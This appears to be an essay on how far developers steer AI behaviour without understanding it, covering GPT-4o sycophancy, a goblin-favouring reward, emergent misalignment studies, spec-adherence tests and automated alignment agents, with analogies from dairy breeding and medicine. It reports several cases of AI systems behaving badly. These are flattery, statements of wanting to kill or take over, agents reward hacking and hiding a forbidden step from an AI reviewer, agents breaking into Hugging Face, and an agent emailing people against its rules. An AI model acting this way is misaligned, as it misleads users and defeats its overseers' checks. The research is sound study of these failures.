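In the spring of 2025, OpenAI wanted to make ChatGPT's default personality more intuitive and effective across many tasks, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the model's sycophancy. OpenAI did not want flattery, which its Model Spec explicitly discouraged.

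OpenAI trained GPT-4o on several reward signals at once. According to its report *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. An April update to the model added a signal from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which seemed useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

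The new version of ChatGPT flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

A toy model, with invented numbers, shows how extra weight on approval can do this. Suppose a chatbot has a fixed budget to divide between quality q and flattery f, so that q² + f² = 1. Training maximises q + wf, where w is the weight that flattery gets because users approve of it. The result is

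q = 1/√(1 + w²) and f = w/√(1 + w²).

Suppose also that flattery harms users half as much as quality helps them. The true value of the chatbot is then

q − 0.5f = (1 − 0.5w)/√(1 + w²).

When w is 0.2, quality is 0.98, flattery is 0.20 and the true value is about 0.88. Raising w to 1 changes both quality and flattery to 0.71 and cuts the true value by 60%, to about 0.35. If users in a trial like quality and flattery equally, their approval, q + f, rises by 20%, from 1.18 to 1.41, so the trial would show an improvement even though the product had become less valuable.

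OpenAI's real trial had a similar result. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But the toy model also predicts that quality would fall by more than a quarter, while OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. The real update may have made the chatbot more flattering without making it noticeably worse at the tasks those tests measured.

The only warning came from experienced staff, whom OpenAI asks to spend time talking to each new model before release. Some of them said that this one felt slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before but had no test for it in its release process. It released the model because the numbers were good, despite a few people's unease. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding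 on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought this decision was the company's biggest mistake.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as expected. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the flattering version for up to five days. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when trials look good.

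OpenAI responded quickly, but it fixed the model's flattery by going back to an older model, which it could do without knowing the cause. Its explanation remains an "early assessment". The report doesn't describe retraining the model without users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to see whether the flattery disappeared.

### Goblins from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5

The second failure was sillier and took much longer to fix. ChatGPT used to offer a choice of personalities, including one called "Nerdy". According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the instructions for "Nerdy" described an enthusiastic mentor who should "undercut pretension through playful use of language". OpenAI trained its models with a reward for this style, but did not know that the reward gave particularly high scores to metaphors about creatures.

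OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff checked its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem especially alarming at the time.

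A few months later GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins even more, and OpenAI investigated again. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per answer as in the other settings.

The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they examined, the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to the answers with those words. The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but a third of the uses of "goblin" appeared without them. Over the course of training, the words had also become more common without the instructions, in nearly the same proportion as with them.

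OpenAI thinks later training then reinforced the habit. Models write some of the examples that OpenAI uses for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of the examples for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also overused. Scores alone can also pass on a habit. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge model's preference passed to the model it was scoring, even though the preference accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in the scores.

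OpenAI took about four months to get from first measuring its models' habit of mentioning creatures to finding the cause. It withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. OpenAI never meant that model to sound nerdy and never gave it a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins even more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, telling the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

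The repair supports the view that makers can correct what they don't fully understand. OpenAI found the faulty reward by comparing answers and scores, and its report mentions no examination of the network's internal activity. OpenAI still hasn't explained why a reward for playful language favoured goblins in particular, but mentions of goblins are easy to count. If a reward had taught the model to be slightly too kind to one side in political arguments, the habit could have spread in the same way, with no single word to search for.

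### Grok's instructions

Instructions, like rewards, can produce behavior that a developer did not intend. In July 2025, as MIRI recounts, Elon Musk's company xAI told its chatbot Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks. Musk admitted that it had been "too eager to please" and complained that changing the instructions could not fix problems in the underlying model. xAI's stated aim was an AI that seeks the truth, so it clearly did not intend this result. But the instruction invited provocation, which makes it harder to say how much of the outcome came from the wording and how much from the training.

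OpenAI's agents departed more seriously from what their developer wanted when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, since OpenAI had meant them to attack only targets inside a test.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that harmful behaviour can spread beyond its original setting, as the goblins did. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws, and then asked it about other things. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the model sometimes said it was willing to kill people or wanted to take over the world. Nothing like this appeared in the training examples. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

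The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected after seeing interesting results. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and the same flawed code had much less effect when the examples presented it as material for a security course. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in a coding model from Alibaba.

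*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that the problem also arose outside code. The researchers trained GPT-4o on wrong advice in one of eight fields, such as health, law or car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The researchers also produced the effect in another model, o3-mini, through reinforcement learning that gave higher scores to inaccurate answers. Because a score contains much less information than a written example, they suspect that training activated something the model had already learned.

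"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" describes a "toxic persona" feature that OpenAI researchers found in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder. Turning the feature up made the ordinary GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down reduced misalignment in versions that had been fine-tuned on bad data. Some of the badly trained o3-mini models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" character.

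Other researchers dispute why the behaviour spreads. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, distinguishes two families of explanation. In one, the model infers from the bad answers what kind of author wrote them, then imitates that author everywhere. In the other, the behaviour spreads because the weights that training adjusts for the narrow task also affect unrelated answers.

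Nadaf tested these explanations on a model with 14 billion weights. Before any harmful training, he identified a small set of patterns that distinguished reckless speakers from careful ones. Blocking those patterns during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking randomly chosen patterns made no difference. Adding the identified patterns to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results favour the first explanation, but blocking the patterns also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. In his main comparison of actual answers, training on flawed code framed as educational caused at least as much misalignment as training on ordinary flawed code, the opposite of what Betley and colleagues found.

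*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, a developer would have to repair that ability as well as stop the model from playing a villain.

Researchers also disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tested showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models with 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship between the effect and model size. According to the paper, any single rate of misalignment depends on the questions, the judge and the threshold for counting an answer as bad.

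Some of the harm seems avoidable. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. One model had learned 93% of the task after eight of 40 training steps, with no sign of broader problems. In five of the seven training runs where misalignment appeared, stopping early prevented it and preserved at least 90% of what the model had learned. Wang and colleagues reversed misalignment in GPT-4o with about 200 good examples.

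Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, are more doubtful about such repairs. They too saw a misaligned model recover after only 40 good examples, but the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

No company would deliberately train its chatbot on thousands of dangerous answers, so these experiments don't show how often the problem occurs in practice. Ordinary text may also be less likely to cause it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that training on web pages about villains and domination did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers based on those pages did. Developers now use a lot of artificial questions and answers. The experiments show that a developer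 can successfully teach a model one thing and also change other behaviour that nobody thought was connected.

### How closely models follow their makers' documents

Failures attract more attention than models that behave as intended, so a collection of failures gives a gloomy picture. Some researchers have instead tested models against large parts of the documents in which developers describe what they want.

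Guo and Wolfe's test of compliance with OpenAI's Model Spec has 596 short conversations covering 225 of the spec's important clauses. In one, a company has told the model to answer every request with exactly one haiku, and a user asks for three to choose from. The model passes if it writes only one. GPT-4o complied in 72% of the conversations, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, in 87%.

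This is good but qualified evidence that OpenAI gets much of what it asks for. The test uses simple everyday situations, with no attempts to trick the model. Older models were trained before OpenAI wrote some of the current rules, which accounts for part of the improvement. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it matters in real use.

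Rhodes and Singer (2026), of the company Confidential Core AI, put models under more pressure in *BMMS*. They extracted rules from OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, then tested each rule with a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and an attempt to make the model break it. GPT-4o broke the hard rules in OpenAI's Model Spec in 58 of 160 tests, or 36%. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke none of the hard rules in Anthropic's constitution in 88 tests, and a Claude Sonnet model broke them in three of 87.

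The same results look worse when Rhodes and Singer count the share of hard rules that a model broke at least once, which was 70.7% for GPT-4o. If a model fails each test with probability 0.36 and the failures are independent, it will fail at least one of four tests about

1 − 0.64⁴ = 83%

of the time. The real share was lower because the failures were concentrated in certain rules. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but someone who hears only that GPT-4o broke 70.7% of the rules might wrongly conclude that it usually disobeys.

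GPT-4o is also a poor test of whether training transmits the Model Spec, because it came out 16 months before the version of it that Rhodes and Singer used. In a smaller comparison, GPT-5.5, which came out four months after that version, broke the hard rules in 31.7% of cases, against 41.5% for GPT-4o. The two Claude models, which Anthropic had no reason to train on OpenAI's document, broke the same rules in only 22% and 23% of cases.

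These rates are uncertain. GPT-4o's violation rate on a sample of the answers ranged from 22.5% to 42.5%, depending on which of three AI judges scored them. The method also tends to strip exceptions from the rules, which makes models appear to break them more often than they do. But scores from all three judges showed the Claude models following their own hard rules better than GPT-4o followed its own.

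Rhodes and Singer could not detect any advantage for models on their own maker's document, after allowing for Anthropic's constitution being easier to follow than OpenAI's Model Spec. The Claude models did better on the constitution, as one would expect if training had worked, but so did GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, even though Meta had nothing to do with either document.

A high score therefore shows that a company got the behaviour it wanted, but not that the company's particular choices produced it. Most developers want honest, helpful and harmless chatbots, so any of their models might follow most of the rules. To show steering, a model would have to follow the company's unusual choices, which Anthropic's own method tries to isolate. According to *Constitutional Adherence*, a summary of the method, an AI investigator creates situations where the constitution calls for something different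 from what a generally well-behaved model would do.

*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, divides evidence of adherence into how models behave and what developers do to make them behave that way. It finds significant gaps in both. Outsiders can collect evidence of behaviour by questioning a model, but they depend on the developer for most evidence of what it did, including how much a spec document influenced training.

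*GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model's results on everyday tasks cannot establish whether it is aligned with human interests. This is true for rare and dangerous situations. But most of what people want from a chatbot is help with everyday tasks, and for those the results are evidence that developers can steer a model's behavior.

### Automated repair of known failures

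In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported stronger evidence that developers can correct a model's behaviour on purpose. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they asked AI agents to reduce ten faults in other models, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and overconfidence. Two of the three worked with Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 powered the agents.

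Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour. It then saw the new scores on three to five tests and tried again. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or use the test questions in training.

The researchers measured progress on each test as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

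(new score − old score)/(perfect score − old score).

If a model was honest in 60% of cases and training raised this to 80%, the method would have closed half the gap to full honesty. The researchers combined the results by taking their geometric mean, which is zero if any result is zero. Results of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.53, which could look respectable, but their geometric mean is zero. Using the geometric mean made it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting one faulty proxy. When the researchers used only one test for a fault, the improvement did not generalise.

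For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a test the agents had never seen. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and reduced the faults in nearly all of a set of longer simulated conversations.

The agents also beat human researchers, though the contest was unfair. Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with AI safety experience to spend up to eight hours developing an idea for fixing one of seven faults. For each fault, the best automated method did better. But the people could not see results and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents' lower cost is a better reason for optimism. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a human researcher $150, so developers could afford to look for many more repairs.

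The researchers intended to automate the search for better behaviour, but the agents sometimes engaged in reward hacking. The researchers detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those results. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the tests, or hid a forbidden step from the AI reviewer that had to approve their code.

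Most of the models in the study were also far smaller than commercial chatbots. In one early trial, agents trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples, and its scores on the ten faults approached those of the released model. This suggests the approach may work on large models too, but it gives no evidence about faults outside the ten.

### Which intentions come through

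Developers have the most success with behaviour that people can recognise in an answer and measure in several ways, because they can train for it, notice when training has failed and try again. Sycophancy is one of the ten faults that the automated researchers reduced. OpenAI released a sycophantic model in April 2025, when researchers had already been measuring sycophancy for years. The company had written down that it did not want sycophancy, but it did not test for it between training and release.

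Stating an intention clearly also helps after training has finished. Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, simulated a small investment firm whose AI agent had to email a quarterly update to certain clients. The law allowed it to contact only people who had agreed to marketing, and 14 of 415 people met all the firm's conditions. A simulated manager then sent six messages pressing for a larger audience, but never permitted the agent to ignore the conditions. The agent emailed people it should not have in four of 15 runs when its instructions stated the conditions, and in 13 of 15 when they mentioned only "client communications and quarterly reporting". In one of those 13 runs, it emailed 220 people.

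The simulation was small and mostly used one model, but the difference is large. Clear instructions also had limits. Even when the agent could see the conditions, it ignored at least one of them in every run while searching the database, and it usually did not stop until it was about to send the emails.

Developers find it much harder to limit where a behaviour appears. OpenAI trained one personality to use playful language, and several models ended up mentioning goblins. Betley and colleagues trained a model only to write flawed code, and it also made threats. In both cases the training worked, but its effects spread beyond the intended setting. A developer who wants a habit in only one setting has to discover that it has spread and then train against it in the others.

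This breadth could also help developers if good habits spread as easily as bad ones. OpenAI is studying whether rewarding traits such as admitting uncertainty and staying open to correction improves a model's behaviour more generally. It reports that its models' scores for such traits have risen substantially since o3. The models also changed in many other ways over that period, so the rise alone doesn't show that good habits spread.

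Developers' intentions also get lost when a single answer doesn't show whether the model has fulfilled them. Someone who feels better after talking to a flattering chatbot may give it a thumbs-up before any harm from following its advice appears. OpenAI responded to the flattery by promising to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is closer to what OpenAI originally wanted, but a company that waits six months to find out whether its chatbot helped people will have released several new models by then.

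## What farming, medicine and engineering show about directing what is not understood

Chatbots have been in wide use for only a few years, too short a time to show whether people can direct a technology for decades without understanding it. Farming, medicine and engineering have much longer records. Researchers have also studied the question in the laboratory, using a task small enough that they could measure both how well people did and how much they understood.

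### A faster wheel and no better theory

In 2019 Maxime Derex, who studies how cultures accumulate knowledge, and three colleagues asked students in Lille to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes with a weight on each, and the students chose how far each weight sat from the hub. The wheel gathers speed faster if the weights are near the hub, and it gets a better start if they are placed to make the correct side heavier.

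Each student had five tries, then passed the last two settings and their speeds to the next student in a chain of five. Across 14 chains, the average speed rose from 124 metres an hour for the first students to 146 for the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. Afterwards the students answered ten questions about which of two wheels would be faster. The first students got 4.6 right on average and the last got 4.5. In another 14 chains students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels were no faster. Students who inherited a theory about only one of the two factors tended to experiment with that factor, and they understood the other less well than students who had inherited no theory.

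Critics doubted that the questions measured understanding. François Osiurak and colleagues in Lyon noticed that one of the possible answers, "no difference", was always wrong. They explain in *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* that students who expected each answer to be right equally often would have lost about a third of the marks. The team removed the option, wrote longer tests and found that understanding rose along with speed.

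A third team, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues in Gothenburg, repeated the experiment with 90 people (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). They found no link between scores on the questions and the speed of the wheels. But people who wrote better explanations had built faster wheels, and the explanations improved over the first four generations. The team concluded that the original test was flawed, because people practised building wheels and then had to compare pictures of them.

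These results leave open whether people built better wheels because they understood more, or understood more because they had better wheels in front of them. Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex therefore ran two experiments, with 900 people in total, that varied what there was to understand about the task (*The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*). Some people adjusted a digital wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four unlabelled sliders that secretly followed the same physics. The rest moved sliders whose settings each had a random payoff, so there was no pattern to discover.

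Payoffs rose along the chains in all three groups. In the second experiment, they rose by about a penny a generation whether or not the sliders followed a pattern. People whose sliders followed a pattern earned about four pence more on average, mainly because of the first three generations. Watching the wheel roll gave no further advantage.

Repeated tries can bring improvement even without a pattern. Suppose every setting has a random score between 0 and 100, and each person keeps the best setting found so far. The expected best score after n tries is 100n/(n + 1), which is 83 after one person's five tries and 96 after five people have made 25. People need only remember what worked, provided the score measures what they want and keeps the same meaning. The wheel task met both requirements, and a bad wheel used up only one try.

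### Choosing animals by what breeders can measure

Dairy breeders have a harder job. They can record how much milk each cow gives and breed from the best without knowing which genes are responsible, but some of those genes also affect traits that nobody records. If breeders select for trait X, the expected change in another trait Y after one generation (the correlated response) is

CR = i · h(X) · h(Y) · r · σ(Y).

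- i is the intensity of selection, or how far the chosen parents exceed the average for X, in standard deviations.
- h(X) and h(Y) are the square roots of the traits' heritabilities. Heritability is the share of the variation among animals that comes from genetic differences they can pass on.
- r is the genetic correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far genes that raise X also raise Y.
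- σ(Y) is the standard deviation of Y, a measure of how much animals differ.

The chosen parents' genes for X are better than average by i · h(X) genetic standard deviations. A fraction r of that advantage carries over to their genes for Y, and multiplying by h(Y) · σ(Y) converts the result into the units farmers use to measure Y.

Suppose breeders breed only from the fifth of their animals that rank highest for milk, which gives a selection intensity, i, of about 1.4. Suppose also that the heritability of milk is 0.30, that of fertility is 0.04, and the genetic correlation between them is −0.4. Milk then improves by i · h(X)² = 1.4 × 0.30 = 0.42 standard deviations a generation. Fertility changes by 1.4 × 0.548 × 0.2 × (−0.4), a loss of about 0.06 standard deviations, where 0.548 and 0.2 are the square roots of the two heritabilities.

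These numbers are realistic, though the correlation varies between studies. *Breeding Dairy Cattle for Female Fertility and Production* cites an American heritability of 0.04 for one measure of fertility, and a correlation of only −0.18 with protein yield. *Genetic parameters for mid-infrared spectroscopy–predicted fertility* uses Australian data and reports a heritability of 0.05 for the time between calvings. It also reports a correlation of 0.44 between that time and milk yield, so cows with genes for more milk tend to take longer to calve again.

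A loss of 0.06 standard deviations per generation is too small for a farmer to notice, but over eight generations it adds up to about half a standard deviation. If the time cows take to conceive has a standard deviation of 60 days, they would take about 29 days longer.

### Forty years of selection for milk

The actual decline in fertility was about that large. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* (Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues, 2019) reports that annual milk yield rose by 79% between 1964 and 2004, from 6,309 to 11,324 kilograms a cow. Over the same period, the time cows took to conceive rose by about 30 days. No breeder is known to have selected for lower fertility, but the United States had no genetic evaluation for fertility until 2003.

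From 1964, the University of Minnesota kept two groups of Holsteins under the same management, breeding one for milk and leaving the other unselected. Milk production and fertility stayed the same in the unselected group but followed the national trends in the selected group. This suggests that both trends came from breeding rather than from changes in feed or farm routines.

Few arguments about steering can rely on a comparison this good. Breeders wanted more milk, and their choices kept raising production for forty years. They steered a living technology over the long run without knowing how it worked. The same comparison shows that their choices also caused the drift in fertility.

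Ma and colleagues later found that selection had affected roughly 40% of the Holstein genome, including regions with 198 genes known to influence fertility. This helps explain the decline, but breeders had started to correct it sixteen years earlier.

They could have started even sooner. According to *Variance components and correlations of female fertility traits in Chinese Holstein population*, Denmark, Finland and Sweden have included fertility in their breeding goals since 1994, and the genetic trend for Holstein bulls there rose. Norwegian breeders had included it in their goals for even longer. *Genetic control of reproduction in dairy cows under grazing conditions* reports that several measures of fertility in the Norwegian Red stayed roughly constant between 1985 and 2005, while fertility fell globally. This comparison is weaker than Minnesota's because the Norwegian Red is a different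 breed on different farms. But it suggests that American breeders were held back less by a poor understanding of biology than by the lack of a fertility measurement and a reason to use it.

### What it cost to count fertility

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ranks dairy animals with an index called Net Merit, which multiplies an animal's genetic value for each trait by what that trait is worth to a farmer and adds the results. *Lifetime Merit Indexes*, a timeline from the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding, dates the first lifetime index to 1994. In August 2003, USDA added the daughter pregnancy rate, the percentage of available cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period, and gave it 7% of the total weight (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003, *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit*). Its weight rose to 11% in 2010 and returned to 7% in 2014, when USDA added two other measures of conception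 (USDA table reprinted by the farming site AgProud, 2018).

Counting fertility means accepting less milk than breeders could otherwise have had. In the example above, suppose that breeders have one record of each trait for each cow. To hold fertility steady they must give it slightly more weight than milk, and the gain in milk falls from 0.42 standard deviations a generation to about 0.24. If they knew every animal's genetic merit exactly, they could keep

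√(1 − r²) = √(1 − 0.16) = 0.92

of the largest possible gain in milk. Correcting the drift would then cost them 8% of their progress instead of more than 40%.

Breeders moved closer to that position around 2009, when American evaluations began to use DNA markers. The markers are statistical predictors, which a breeder can use without knowing what most of the genes do. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that the genetic trend for fertility then went from close to zero to large and favourable. Breeders could redirect the animals more easily because they could predict better, although they understood the mechanism little better than before.

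Genes were only part of the recovery. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that cows' pregnancy rates have risen faster since 2000 than their genetic merit. This suggests that farmers also got better at managing reproduction, for instance by inseminating cows on a schedule.

American breeders have not tried to restore fertility to its 1964 level. USDA (2025) gives three measures of conception a combined weight of 4.4% in its current index. It expects milk to rise by about 1,540 pounds over a decade while the daughter pregnancy rate falls by 0.2 percentage points, which adds less than a day to the time a cow takes to conceive. It also expects conception rates per insemination to rise by about two points. USDA counts only the direct benefit to a herd's profit, and it puts the cost of each day's delay at $0.75. It publishes another index, in which fertility is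 worth far more, for farms that graze their cows and need them all to calve in the same season. Breeders using the same data can therefore take the breed in different directions, depending on the prices in the formula.

Breeders who look only at scores still miss why a cow scores well. She may have a good pregnancy rate because she ovulates sooner after calving, because her uterus supports pregnancy better, or because she shows more clearly when she is ready to mate. *Targeted use of automated estrus detection and strategies to improve fertility outcomes* lists all three reasons and says that knowing which ones selection has changed should help farmers manage their herds. A cow that shows clear signs of heat does well where farmers watch for them, but she would lose that advantage on a farm that inseminates on a fixed schedule. Even with a perfect record of the score, her breeder might not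 foresee this.

### Hens chosen by the cage

Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes to death, so a hen can affect her neighbours' egg production as well as her own. Suppose that in a cage of nine, one hen lays ten more eggs than average, but her bullying makes each of the other eight lay two fewer. Her net effect on the cage is 10 − 8 × 2 = −6 eggs. A breeder who chooses the best individual layers will breed more hens like her.

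The American geneticist William Muir selected hens by cage instead. He housed hens with the same father together, nine to a cage, and kept or rejected the whole family based on how the group performed. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, deaths fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. That was about the same as among unselected hens housed alone, where no other hen could peck them.

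Muir needed to know that hens affect each other, or he would have had no reason to score the cage, but he did not need to know which genes make hens aggressive. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* describes the theory behind this method, which separates a gene's effect on the animal that carries it from its effect on other animals. That theory is a kind of understanding, even though it doesn't explain what happens inside a hen. Dairy breeders needed a similar understanding to see that they should record fertility as well as milk.

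### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

Bayer started selling aspirin in 1899, but the British pharmacologist John Vane didn't discover until 1971 that it relieves pain by blocking the production of substances called prostaglandins. Patients with headaches could tell that it worked. The benefit of a treatment that saves one life in forty is much harder to see, because a doctor with a few dozen patients can't distinguish it from luck.

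Researchers solved this problem with randomised trials. They assign patients by chance to a drug or a dummy pill, so that the groups are alike on average, even in ways nobody has thought of. The ISIS-2 trial, published in 1988, included about 17,000 people with suspected heart attacks. Over five weeks, 11.8% of those on a dummy pill died of heart attacks, strokes and similar causes, compared with 9.4% of those on aspirin. The gap is about five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With only 100 people in each group, the same rates would have meant about 12 deaths against 9, a difference that chance could easily explain.

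By 1988 researchers knew that aspirin makes blood less likely to clot, which gave them a reason to test it. But the trial would have had the same result even if they had known nothing about clotting.

Doctors who trusted a mechanism without such a test sometimes did great harm. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but when researchers compared two of these drugs with a dummy pill, 7.7% of the patients taking the drugs died within about ten months, against 3.0% of those taking the dummy pill. The doctors' explanation was plausible but left out something important, like the half-right theories that narrowed the students' experiments with the wheel.

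Trials also miss rare side effects. A reaction that occurs in one patient in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 people. Parents had given aspirin to children for about eighty years when, around 1980, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness that follows infections such as flu. Reported American cases peaked at 555 in a year, then fell after official warnings to a few dozen a year and later almost to none. People corrected this mistake after decades of harm, even though scientists still do not fully understand how aspirin contributes to the illness.

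### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for nausea. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects, often shortened or missing limbs. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, after doctors in Germany and Australia linked it to the defects.

Thalidomide often harmed babies whose mothers took it during a period of about two weeks in early pregnancy, so testing it on more adults would not have revealed the harm. Even a test on pregnant rats could have missed it, because rats and mice, unlike rabbits, largely resist the effect. The company had not tested the drug on a susceptible species at the right stage of pregnancy, and nobody knew enough about how it acted to predict which species were susceptible.

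The United States mostly escaped the harm from thalidomide because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was poor and kept asking for more. She did not know then that the drug harmed unborn babies. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove with well-controlled studies that a drug works before they could sell it. Regulators in several countries also began to demand tests for harm to offspring, usually in more than one species. These rules broadened testing and put the burden of proof on the maker, but they did not require anyone to explain how a drug works.

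Doctors later found good uses for thalidomide. American regulators approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy and in 2006 for a bone marrow cancer, with strict rules to prevent pregnancy. Researchers in Japan did not identify the main protein through which it damages embryos until 2010. Their discovery helped explain why some species resist the drug, and it gave chemists a way to design a family of new medicines that make cells destroy unwanted proteins. Testing had been enough to make thalidomide useful and tolerably safe, but without an understanding of how the drug works, it would probably not have led to these new medicines.

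### Mokyr's thesis and the steam engine

Joel Mokyr built a general argument on this difference in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002). He calls the knowledge of why a technique works its epistemic base. A technique with a narrow base can work very well, but inventors have little idea which changes are worth trying, so they waste effort and improvement tends to stop. Users also struggle to adapt the technique when conditions change. A base can be wider or narrower, and it doesn't have to be complete or even entirely correct.

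Vaccination fits the thesis. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that cowpox protects people against smallpox, but he had no theory of microbes or immunity from which to work out how to make other vaccines. Louis Pasteur and others developed more only from about 1880, after learning that microbes cause disease. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* makes a related point about people who prepare manioc, a root crop, by steps whose purpose they don't know. The method keeps working while conditions stay the same, but someone who has to replace a material or move to a new environment will often need to know what each step is for.

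The steam engine is a harder case for Mokyr, because engineers improved it for more than a century without a science of heat and work. Thomas Newcomen built his first successful engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Engineers later compared engines by their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could lift one foot with a bushel of coal. Around 1770 John Smeaton measured engines near Newcastle and found an average duty of about 5.6 million. He experimented on a model, changing one part at a time, and then built a full-sized engine that reached about 9.5 million. James Watt roughly doubled this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, which kept the cylinder hot.

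From 1811, mine owners in Cornwall had monthly reports published on the design and performance of their engines. Each engineer could see what others had tried and how well it had worked, much as the students in Lille saw the previous settings and speeds. The average duty rose from below 20 million when the reports began to above 50 million by the 1840s.

The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of a theory in 1824, but few people took notice until about 1850. In its modern form, his result is that an engine can turn at most a share

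1 − T(cold)/T(hot)

of its heat into work, with temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 40°C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16%. At 200°C it is 34%. Cornish engineers had already adopted hotter, high-pressure steam because it saved coal. The theory explained why it did and, unlike any number of monthly reports, showed how much improvement was left.

Thermodynamics also led to different machines. Rudolf Diesel had studied it, and in the 1890s he set out to build an engine that would come closer to Carnot's limit on efficiency. He never achieved his original design, but by 1897 he had an engine that turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work, well above the steam engines of the time.

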